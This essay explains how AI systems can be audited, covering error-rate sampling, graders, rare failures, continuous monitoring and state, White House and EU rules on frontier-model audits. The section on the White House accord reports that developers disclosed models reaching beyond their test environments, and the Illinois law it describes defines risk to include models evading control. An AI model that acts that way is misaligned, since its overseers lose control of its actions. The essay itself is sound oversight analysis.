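Suppose the auditor draws n answers at random and finds no errors. If the assistant's true error rate is p, each answer has a probability of 1 − p of being right, and the probability that all n are right is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this probability is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 answers, the bound is about 3%. For 299 answers, it is just under 1%. A quick approximation is 3 ÷ n.

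If the auditor finds one error, the calculation must also include the probability of exactly one error:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

With one error, the auditor needs about 473 answers to get the bound down to 1%. With two errors the number is 628, and with three it is 773.

The 95% means that if auditors used the method repeatedly with a fixed sample size, the bound would be at or above the true error rate at least 95% of the time. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out that the bound doesn't give the probability that a particular system's error rate is below it.

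### False passes and false fails

"Pass if at most one answer in 100 is wrong" is a weak test of a 1% limit, because an assistant with a true error rate of 3% would pass about 19% of the time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a stricter rule: a system passes only if the upper bound on its error rate is within the limit. Every row below except the first follows that rule.

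| Answers marked | Most errors allowed | Passes if true rate is 0.5% | Passes if true rate is just over 1% | Passes if true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 91% | 74% | 19% |
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 79% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% | 3% | Under 0.1% |

The test with 299 answers prevents most false passes, but it also fails an assistant with half the permitted error rate 78% of the time. For a fixed sample size, allowing more errors reduces false fails but increases false passes. Reducing both requires marking more answers. For the bank, 2,000 answers might be a reasonable compromise. If two people each spend two minutes on every answer, the marking takes about 130 hours in total.

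The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025), the British standard on sampling in financial audits, treats false passes as the auditor's main concern because they are more likely to lead to a wrong opinion. False fails usually lead to extra work. But the balance should depend on the consequences of each error. If failing the audit meant switching off an assistant that makes fewer mistakes than staff do, a false fail would harm customers too.

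Kaur uses the harm from each kind of wrong decision to set how strong the evidence must be. Suppose releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as harmful as delaying a safe one, and the two are equally likely before testing. If "unsafe" means an error rate of 1% and "safe" means 0.5%, the rule requires 915 trials without an error, about three times the 299 needed to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

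Auditors can also raise the risk of a false pass by extending a sample when they dislike the result. Suppose an auditor plans to mark 299 answers, finds one error, and continues to 473 in the hope of finding no more. Either sample size is valid if the auditor chooses it in advance. But if the auditor allows a pass at either point, an assistant with an error rate just over 1% will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

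The IAASB suggests that an auditor doing limited assurance work who finds a 9% error rate may need to investigate further, even though the criteria allow 10%. The auditor should plan for this by setting the rules for a second sample before drawing the first.

Using several pass marks creates a similar problem. If the bank has one limit for all errors and another for expensive ones, and the auditor calculates a 95% bound for each, the method guarantees only 90% confidence that both bounds hold. Calculating each bound at 97.5% restores the overall 95%.

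Two of the FRC's rules are also useful here, because without them the bank could keep its worst conversations out of the error count by losing the records or explaining the errors away. A missing record counts as an error if the auditor has no other suitable way to check it. The auditor can dismiss an error as a one-off only with a high degree of certainty that it doesn't represent others.

### Test questions that resemble each other

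These calculations assume that each trial is independent. Test writers often break this assumption by writing several versions of the same question. If the assistant misunderstands the overdraft rules, it will probably get most versions of an overdraft question wrong, so its answers to ten versions provide much less information than its answers to ten unrelated questions.

A standard formula estimates how many independent trials the test is worth:

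effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here, n is the total number of trials, m is the number of versions per scenario, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results are within a scenario. If ρ is 0, the versions are as informative as unrelated questions. If ρ is 1, the system gets either every version of a scenario right or every version wrong.

With 300 trials, ten versions per scenario and a ρ of 0.5, the effective sample size is 300 ÷ 5.5, or about 55. If the auditor finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 5% instead of 1%.

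The effect can be large. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 2,400 answers from language models using only 120 prompts. With a measured ρ of 0.258, those answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. Translations can cause the same problem, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) lists tests that ask the same question in many languages among those that need a correction. If the bank's test has 100 questions in three languages, the auditor shouldn't treat it as 300 independent questions.

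When there are no errors, the results contain no information about ρ, so the auditor must estimate it from earlier tests or assume a high value. Kaur also warns that putting an effective sample size into the formula for the upper bound gives only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that accounts for the similarity directly. A simpler but stricter option is to count each scenario as one trial, in which case thirty scenarios without errors give an upper bound of 9.5%.

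Testers who adapt their questions as they go face an extreme version of this problem. If an expert sends 100 messages to the assistant and bases each on the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole attempt as one trial. To get a second trial, somebody has to start again without using what the first tester learned.

The bank can avoid most of these problems by drawing individual answers at random from all the answers the assistant gave during the quarter. Similar answers don't bias such a sample or make it less precise. But if the auditor draws 300 conversations and marks every answer in them, the answers within each conversation may be related, and the correction applies again.

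### Errors that the grader misses

Marking 2,000 answers by hand is expensive, so the bank may want to use another AI model. Suppose this automated grader never marks a right answer wrong but misses 30% of wrong answers. If the assistant's true error rate is 1%, the measured rate will average 0.7%. To bound the true rate at 1% after finding no errors, the auditor would need 427 answers instead of 299.

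False alarms can distort the result even more, because right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones. If the same grader also marks 1% of right answers wrong, the reported error rate rises to about 1.7%, and the assistant could fail because of the grader's mistakes.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that goes back to a 1978 formula. In terms of errors, it is:

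true error rate = (reported error rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

The auditor estimates the grader's miss rate and false alarm rate by having people mark some of the same answers. This is difficult when errors are rare. People who mark 1,000 of the assistant's answers may find only ten errors. If the grader missed three of those, its miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

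The auditor could collect more wrong answers from old complaints or write some. The correction works even if this set contains a much larger share of errors than real use, as long as the grader is equally good at spotting them in both. But invented errors may be more obvious than real ones, which would make the correction wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that its own checks on graders would not detect such a mismatch.

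Asking the same grader to rate an item several times helps little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one test, ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth only about one to two independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

The bank would probably do better to have people mark a random sample than to use an automated grader. Correcting for a grader's errors requires people to mark some answers, and Lee and colleagues give a formula for when the corrected estimate is more precise than one based on people marking the same number of answers. If 99% of the assistant's answers are right, the grader must correctly judge slightly more than 99% of the right answers and slightly more than 99% of the wrong ones. None of the seven graders they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was good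 enough to beat human marking. An automated grader can still search the remaining conversations for suspicious answers, as long as the auditor keeps these separate from the random sample.

### Failures too rare to find by sampling

Some failures are so serious that even a very low rate would be unacceptable. Suppose the assistant occasionally reveals another customer's account details while explaining a charge. If it does this once in every 100,000 answers and answers a million questions a year, it will expose ten customers' details each year.

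| Rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Trials needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

The figure of three billion comes from *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). Common AI benchmarks are far too small to detect rare failures reliably. Kaur calculates that a model producing harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of completing AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, without a failure. For very rare harms, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building ever larger tests.

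Levy and Perl are more optimistic and propose certifying a car's automatic braking system against aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, using a statistical method to estimate the failure rate. But the inequality they use to calculate the margin of error would require more than two billion billion samples to achieve that precision with 99% confidence. Their example is a proof of concept that they have not yet validated on a deployed system. Aviation doesn't rely on sampling alone, because its software standard also requires a traceable development process.

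Criteria on safeguards can partly fill the gap. For the privacy failure, the bank could require that the assistant can open only the logged-in customer's account, that a filter checks each answer for other customers' details, and that staff can switch the assistant off within 15 minutes. An auditor can test these safeguards directly by requesting another customer's data, planting such data in draft answers, and running a shutdown drill.

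Testing a safeguard separately can also reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose 2,995 tests of the assistant without the filter produce no privacy failures, and the filter then catches all 299 planted failures. The 95% upper bounds on the failure rates are 1 in 1,000 for the assistant and 1 in 100 for the filter. Multiplying them gives a combined bound of 1 in 100,000 from fewer than 3,300 tests, but the overall confidence is only 90%.

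This calculation depends on the planted failures resembling real ones. A filter that recognises account numbers written in digits may miss one written in words. Auditors also can't plant a type of failure they haven't thought of. Good safeguards make a serious failure less likely, but an auditor can't use them to claim that its rate is below a particular number unless the tests cover the ways it could happen.

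### Auditing as continuous risk measurement

A sample from July to September provides little evidence about an assistant that the bank changes in October. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes treating auditing as a statistical problem of monitoring whether a system breaks set limits. Auditors would keep estimating the risk that the system violates a requirement such as fairness or safety, rather than test it once, and somebody would intervene if that risk became unacceptable.

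For the bank, this could mean marking a fresh random sample every week and updating the estimated error rate. If the rate had probably risen above 1%, the bank would send fee questions to staff until it had fixed the problem. An outdated fee schedule might then mislead customers for a week or two instead of a quarter.

Frequent testing needs different statistical methods. If each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Vadlamani and colleagues point to methods that remain valid however often the auditor checks. These methods need somewhat more data, though *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* found that its version increased the number of trials by only a small factor.

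The proposal is a position paper, so it doesn't include a trial of the whole approach. It also leaves open who should set the limits. Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge that safety in particular lacks trusted definitions, and they give the example of COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the software wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The software's developer replied that the scores were fair by a different measure. More frequent monitoring would have made both sides' figures more precise, but it would not have settled which measure the courts should use.

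## When the audited company writes the criteria

An auditor can use the bank's fee schedule to check whether an answer about fees is right. Frontier developers have no comparable reference for the questions people most want answered about their models, such as whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. There are no agreed, detailed criteria for how to test for these dangers or how much risk is acceptable.

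*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights non-profit, explains why. Experts agree on little about which risks matter most and how they might arise. It is also hard to predict how people will use a system, and still hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

Auditors often fall back on the company's own safety policy. A typical policy describes the dangers the company looks for, the tests it runs and the safeguards it promises. An auditor can check whether the company kept those promises, but the company has then written the criteria for its own audit.

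### Three questions about a safety policy

An audit of a frontier developer can ask three different questions, and each one needs its own criteria.

| Question | Criteria | Typical evidence | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the company's claims true? | The claims, once their terms have definitions | Original test results and logs | Anything the company did not mention |
| Did the company follow its policy? | The policy | Dated records of tests and decisions | Whether the promises were worth making |
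| Is the policy good enough? | Something outside the policy, such as a law, an agreed practice or a limit on harm | Tests that the policy does not require; past incidents | Whether staff will follow it |

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors verify a company's claims, then judge its systems and practices against its stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. Regulations and best practices could answer the third question, but so far neither contains much detail.

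An invented policy clause shows why the third question matters. Suppose the supplier of the model behind the bank's assistant is a frontier developer, and its safety policy includes this promise:

*Before we release a major new model, we give it 40 hacking tasks. If it completes fewer than 20, we release it without extra safeguards.*

The supplier runs the test and announces that its new model "completed 14 of 40 hacking tasks, below the limit in our safety policy". An auditor reads the logs, re-marks the results and confirms that the test took place before the release. The claim is true, and the supplier followed its policy.

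The auditor then gives the model 20 attempts at each task, since a criminal could try that often, and it completes 31. The supplier had allowed one attempt, and its policy didn't require more. The policy has other gaps too:

- It gives no reason for the limit of 20. A model that completes the 19 hardest tasks may be more dangerous than one that completes 25 easy ones.
- The supplier decides what counts as "major". It could make a model much better at hacking through a series of small updates and never repeat the test.
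- The test comes before release, so staff could use an untested model inside the company for months.

The auditor needs criteria from outside the policy to turn these complaints into findings. One such criterion might require testers to try at least as hard as a capable criminal would. Without it, the supplier can reply that 20 attempts is just the auditor's preference.

An audit that skips the third question can even rank companies in the wrong order. Suppose a rival promises 20 attempts at every task, but its staff stop after 15 on three of them. Only the rival has broken its policy, although it tested its model far more thoroughly than the supplier did.

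The first two questions are still worth asking, because companies do cut corners. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models. Months later, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was hacked, and OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the hack. An auditor who could interview staff might have learned of their concerns without any new technical standard.

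### What Illinois will ask auditors to check

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rules to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It covers "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction,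 carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

From 2028, each of these companies must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its unreleased models and the risks of using models internally.

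The Act doesn't set any of those thresholds. The supplier could put its hacking clause under that heading, and the limit of 20 tasks would be as acceptable as a limit of five. One of the ten topics is how the company incorporates national and international standards and the industry's best practices. This doesn't necessarily bring in outside criteria, because a company could write that it reviews relevant standards every year and adopts those that suit its models.

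The yearly audit covers compliance with this whole part of the Act, including the duty to follow the framework and a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the framework. Auditors will therefore have to address the first two questions. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as checking whether companies comply with "their own standards".

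The audit addresses the third question only marginally. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail and include any recommendations for improvement where the company has deviated from the requirements. But those recommendations concern how the company ensures compliance, so an auditor who thinks the hacking limit is far too high has no clear duty to mention it.

Two phrases will need interpretation before the first audits. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", a term the Act does not define. If a company tested nine of its ten new models as promised, one auditor might call that substantial compliance. Another might disagree because the tenth was the most capable.

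The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any. If auditors take this phrase to include ISAE 3000 or its American counterpart, they will have to check whether the company's own policy is suitable as criteria, and they would have good reason to doubt its neutrality. An auditor who found a promise of "appropriate safeguards" could insist that the company define the term before the work began. But the Act doesn't require auditors to read the phrase this way, and a company would probably prefer an auditor who reads it more narrowly.

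The rules on independence are firmer. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Redactions could also hide the criteria. A company may remove material from its published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what it removed and why. A company might have a good reason to conceal exactly which weapons-related tasks it tests. But if it also removes the limit, readers will learn that the company met a standard they can't see.

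The federal government might eventually set the criteria instead. Illinois officials can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires equivalent incident reports and outside audits, and a company that follows it will count as complying with the Act to that extent.

### States that have started a process

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely tracking the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Like the Illinois law, California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Its text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", the same wording as in the Illinois law.

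Neither California nor New York requires an audit, so readers there have to take a developer's word that it followed its policy. If a developer voluntarily hires an auditor, the auditor could use the published framework as criteria, with the same weakness on the third question. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The Illinois law supports this view, since vague terms in California's law can carry over into other states' laws.

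The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises three newer state laws on auditors and their standards. The coalition campaigns for such laws, and its staff testified at hearings on the California measures.

- **California's SB 813** asks a state agency to convene working groups that will establish standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations", the term for outside bodies that check AI developers.
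- **California's AB 1405** creates a state registry of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.
- **Virginia's HB 797** directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license such auditors. Legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

SB 813 is the most relevant to the choice of criteria, because its working groups could write standards that no single developer controls. But if most of the members with technical knowledge come from the developers, the standards may look much like the companies' existing policies.

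A registry or licence determines who may audit, but not what the auditor must check. A registered auditor could confirm that the supplier followed its hacking clause and still have no criteria for judging the clause itself. If California's registry opens before the working groups finish, readers might also take registration to mean that agreed standards already exist.

### The White House accord

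On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. The companies should have:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
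3. an independent external "auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

The accord's clearest criterion is that companies should make sure their models do not hack or gain access to technical systems in unintended ways. If an auditor reads this literally, a single incident is a failure, and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI would already have failed because all three have disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments. An auditor could instead decide that the controls worked if staff detected the breach within minutes and stopped it. The accord gives no basis for choosing between these readings, so two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about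 the same incident.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies have since agreed to each hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. The minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, and there is no date for finishing an audit.

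The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the audits. That could be useful, because an auditor who sees a draft can object to vague terms before anyone relies on them. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later have to judge them. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes a similar point about firms that help design the controls they review. It is safest for the auditor to point out where a draft is unclear or incomplete and leave the company to rewrite it.

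Desai's main criticism is that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Schellman sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is valid, because "auditor or evaluator" could cover both an accountancy firm that spends six months with a company's records and a small team that tests one model for a week.

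The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If they publish these, auditors can at least judge all six companies by the same criteria. Those criteria would still come from the companies under audit, and six competitors can most easily agree on practices they all already follow.

### Broad duties in Europe

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is more detailed. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory can't leave one of these risks out of its policy to avoid testing for it.

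The code requires each signatory to define measurable levels of risk and justify how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Signatories must also regularly review their frameworks for "adherence" and "adequacy", which correspond to the second and third questions. But the company chooses the levels and carries out the review itself. The supplier would have to explain its limit of 20 hacking tasks to the EU's AI Office, which is more than Illinois requires. However, the code contains no limit for the office to compare it with.

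Europe has more experience auditing broad duties under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Some of their duties are about results. For instance, they must handle reports of illegal content in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and their measures against serious risks to society must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective".

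Auditors of these platforms therefore can't avoid the third question. A platform might follow its own policy on election disinformation exactly and still break the law if the policy is ineffective. The Illinois audits mostly check whether a company kept its own promises, which is easier to determine. The European audits address a more useful question, but someone has to define "effective" before an auditor can answer it.

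Platforms supply some of the missing criteria. The EU's rules for these audits require a platform to give its auditor the "benchmarks" it uses to monitor its own compliance. An auditor who has reservations about them can reach a conclusion of "positive with comments". Suppose one platform defines "timely" as a decision within 24 hours and another as one within seven days. If each meets its own limit, both could receive a positive conclusion, and a reader would have to check the comments to see that one limit is seven times as long as the other.

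Brown noted that each audit firm had to build its own criteria for how algorithms behaved, so two firms might have reached different conclusions about the same recommendation system. Nobody can rank the platforms by their audit results without first comparing the criteria. Frontier audits are likely to have the same problem if laws require auditors to judge whether safeguards are adequate but let each firm define "adequate".

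### What the rules supply

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it gives an auditor | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The company's framework, and a legal duty to follow it | Acceptable risk; "substantially complied"; which audit standards apply |
| California SB 53 | In force | The company's framework | Acceptable risk; it requires no audit |
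| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted; they start working groups and a registry | Possible future standards, and a list of permitted auditors | The standards |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted; it starts a study | Nothing yet | What licensed auditors would check |
| EU code of practice | Published and voluntary | Four named risks, and a duty to justify limits | The limits |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force for large platforms, not for AI developers as such | Duties about results as well as procedures | Terms such as "timely" and "effective" |
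| White House accord | Signed and voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December 2026 | A four-layer structure | Minimum controls; who qualifies as an auditor; when audits must finish |

None of these rules gives auditors a limit on how dangerous a model may be. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk comes closest, but it specifies only the size of a disaster (50 casualties or $1 billion in damage) and leaves out how likely one may be before a company has to act.

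### The case for self-written criteria

The best argument for letting companies write their own criteria is speed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that AI progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks now emerge while companies are still developing a model. A company that notices a new danger can change its policy within a week, while standards bodies take years. The European ones missed their deadline for the AI Act.

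Self-written criteria can also fit a company better. A developer that offers its model only through its own app can promise to monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. A developer that lets anyone download its model can't do this, so it needs stricter tests before release. A rule requiring monitoring would be useless for that developer, and a ban on downloads might be excessive for a weak model.

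Public commitments are also valuable. Once the Illinois framework rules apply, a company that breaks a promise in its framework will be breaking the law. Outsiders can read the promises, compare companies and ask why one tests for a danger that another ignores. If legislators had waited until experts agreed on every threshold, they would have had nothing to enforce.

### The case against them

Auditing a company against its own policy also gives it a reason to promise less. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of breaking each promise in its policy in a given year, independently of the others. A company with 10 promises has a 40% chance of breaking at least one, and a company with 50 has a 92% chance. The more detailed policy may protect the public better, but it will probably produce the worse audit report. Lawyers who notice this will advise their clients to replace "we will run 20 attempts"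 with "we will make appropriate efforts".

Vague promises are easier to keep and harder to audit. A company that promises "appropriate efforts" could make one attempt or 100 and present either as compliance. Such a criterion fails ICAEW's test for vagueness and is unsuitable under ISAE 3000, but the public may not realise this when the company announces that an auditor found no breaches.

Companies can also change the criteria when a result is inconvenient. Suppose the supplier's next model completes 26 of the 40 hacking tasks. On 1 March, the supplier raises its limit from 20 to 30, and the next day it releases the model without extra safeguards. The release complies with the policy in force that day. Nobody has to approve the change, but Illinois will require the supplier to publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days. The public might therefore not see the new limit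 until the end of March, although the supplier must summarise its risk assessments when it releases the model, which could alert a careful reader sooner.

Competition makes all three problems worse. A developer that sets a strict limit may have to delay a model while a rival with a looser limit releases one. Both can truthfully advertise that they comply with their own safety policies.

### Who else could write them

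Brundage and colleagues write that developers can currently have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. They want auditors to be able to define their own metrics and criteria instead of only confirming that a company's chosen approach works as described. In the hacking example, the auditor could decide on 20 attempts without the supplier's consent.

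Their proposal also calls for a standardised process, which can be reconciled with this freedom if the standard fixes the question and the auditor chooses the test. For example, every auditor might have to establish whether a capable criminal could use the model for a serious cyberattack. One could choose 20 attempts at each task and another a week of work by a team of hackers, and each would publish its reasons. Readers could then compare the answers, taking into account how hard each auditor had tried.

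Moving the choice from the company to its auditor achieves little if the company can shop around for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- standard terms of engagement that stop companies from choosing the most favourable auditor
- waiting periods for people who move between audit firms and developers, in either direction
- ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit
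- accreditation for auditors, which they could lose
- an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States

The last of these could also produce shared criteria. The new body would be a non-profit that could work as fast as the private sector, but the government would have final approval of its standards. This division of labour is promising, but it would take time to set up, and the accord's first auditors start work within weeks. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing. That is a reason to look closely at who would write the new body's standards, though it doesn't weaken the argument that companies shouldn't choose all their own tests.

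The Center for Democracy and Technology is more wary. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important ways risks arise, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's law on hiring tools, which appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Frontier audits that concentrate on catastrophic risk could also be too narrow. If a developer had an excellent record on biological weapons risk but its chatbot encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves, the Illinois audit would not have to mention the chatbot's behaviour.

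The center also points out that recent proposals differ over who should do the assessing. Some would create a market of outside verifiers. Others prefer a single independent body, a government office that approves systems before release, or outsiders placed inside AI companies. This choice also affects the criteria. A market of verifiers can produce a variety of tests but also lets companies choose easy ones, while a single body would apply the same criteria, including any mistakes in them, to every company.

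The AI Security Institute's plan, published in October 2026, is less ambitious about enforcement but comes closer to providing the technical detail that auditors lack. The institute, which has tested frontier models for three years, intends to identify the practices and controls that developers most urgently need, and to work with them and others to establish best practice. The results could later inform formal standards. The institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements", so companies could ignore its advice.

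Even voluntary best practice would help with the third question. Suppose the institute and several developers agreed that tests for hacking ability should let the model use tools and make repeated attempts. An auditor could then report that the supplier's single-attempt test fell short of a published practice. The supplier could still disagree, but it would have to explain why its method was better than the one its competitors had accepted. Developers who help write the practices may settle for what they find convenient, so people with no stake in the companies should take part too.

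### What an auditor can do in the meantime

An auditor hired before any such standards exist can still ask for a better policy. The supplier's hacking clause might become:

*Before staff or customers use any new or updated model, outside testers give it 40 hacking tasks, with tools and 20 attempts at each. If it completes 10 or more, nobody outside the test team may use it until a second outside team has spent ten days trying to get past its safeguards and failed. We publish any change to this clause, with reasons, at least 60 days before it takes effect.*

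The new clause closes the gaps on effort, small updates and internal use. The 60 days' notice prevents the supplier from raising the limit just before a release. An exception for urgent changes could let the supplier tighten the clause without notice, but not loosen it.

The auditor should also keep a dated copy of each version of the policy and apply the version in force on the day of each decision. If the supplier has loosened the clause, the auditor can recalculate the result under the old version and report both results. Where the policy doesn't cover an issue, the auditor can propose outside criteria before testing starts, perhaps from the EU code's list of risks or the practices of other developers, and ask the board committee to accept them. If the company refuses, the auditor can still report on its claims and its compliance with the policy, but has no suitable criteria for concluding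 that the policy is good enough.

Buyers can press developers to accept outside criteria. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require frontier audits when they buy AI. A health ministry could name its criteria in the contract, including tests for dangers that the developer's policy leaves out. That may be faster than waiting for a law, because a developer that rejects the criteria loses the sale.

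The limit of 10 tasks is still the hardest part of the new clause to defend. To justify it, the supplier would need evidence of how much real damage a model with that score could help someone do, perhaps from a trial comparing what novices can achieve with and without the model. The supplier should publish that evidence with the limit, so that an outside expert who thinks the limit should be five can challenge the reasoning.

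## Wording the conclusion and deciding how long it holds

After marking the assistant's answers, the auditor has to write a conclusion that customers can use. "The assistant is accurate" could mean that its answers match the fee schedule, that few customers complained, or that it did well on a finance quiz. The IAASB warns that without suitable criteria, any conclusion is open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding.

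### Two kinds of error

An auditor can wrongly conclude that the criteria were met. Suppose the bank states that at most 1% of the assistant's answers were wrong, but the true figure is 2%, and the auditor's sample happens to contain too few errors to show it. The IAASB calls the risk of this mistake "engagement risk". This risk usually has three parts: the bank's staff may mark difficult answers wrongly, their supervisor may not notice, and the auditor's own tests may miss the problem. The auditor directly influences only the last, for example by marking more answers or adding a second marker.

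An auditor can also correctly conclude that the criteria were met when those criteria miss what users need. If answers only have to match the fee schedule loaded into the assistant, July's answers will all pass even if a fault leaves June's fees in place all month. The auditor could check every answer twice without making a mistake and report an error rate of zero. Engagement risk would be close to nil, but customers would still have been given the wrong fee.

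More evidence reduces only the first kind of error. In the July example, a larger sample would make a misleading report look more convincing. The only remedy is a better criterion, such as one that refers to the schedule the bank published that day.

### When the criteria turn out to be unsuitable

An auditor who finds the problem before accepting the work can ask the bank to fix the criteria, narrow the audit to the part they fit, or decline. Unless a law requires the audit, the auditor must decline if the client's restrictions would make it impossible to reach any conclusion. A bank's refusal to show the auditor its conversation logs would probably be such a restriction.

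If the problem emerges later, the auditor first discusses it with the bank and decides whether they can resolve it. If they can't, the auditor must consider withdrawing, where the law allows this. An auditor who stays has to give one of three "modified" conclusions:

| Conclusion | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | The bank's statement is fair, except for a stated matter | The schedule gives no amounts for international transfers, so nobody can judge those answers, which make up 3% of the total |
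| Adverse | The bank's statement is not fair | The criteria hide most of the wrong answers about every type of fee |
| Disclaimer | The auditor gives no conclusion | The criterion is that answers are "clear", and the bank's statement openly says that markers disagree about most of them |

The choice depends on whether the criteria are likely to mislead users and on how "pervasive" the problem is. If the criteria are likely to mislead, the IAASB considers a qualified or adverse conclusion appropriate. Otherwise, it suggests a qualified conclusion or a disclaimer. A problem is pervasive if it extends beyond particular aspects of the result, affects a substantial proportion of it, or concerns a disclosure that users need in order to understand the result.

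The standard's own example is an auditor who discovers, after accepting the work, that applying the criteria produces biased information. If the bias is material and pervasive, an adverse conclusion is appropriate. For the bank, this could happen if the criteria counted an answer as wrong only when a customer complained and the bank upheld the complaint. The bank reports an error rate of 0.1%. The auditor compares 500 random answers with the fee schedule and finds 20 wrong, or 4%, spread across every type of fee. The bank has applied its criteria perfectly, so there is no arithmetic to correct. The auditor might write:

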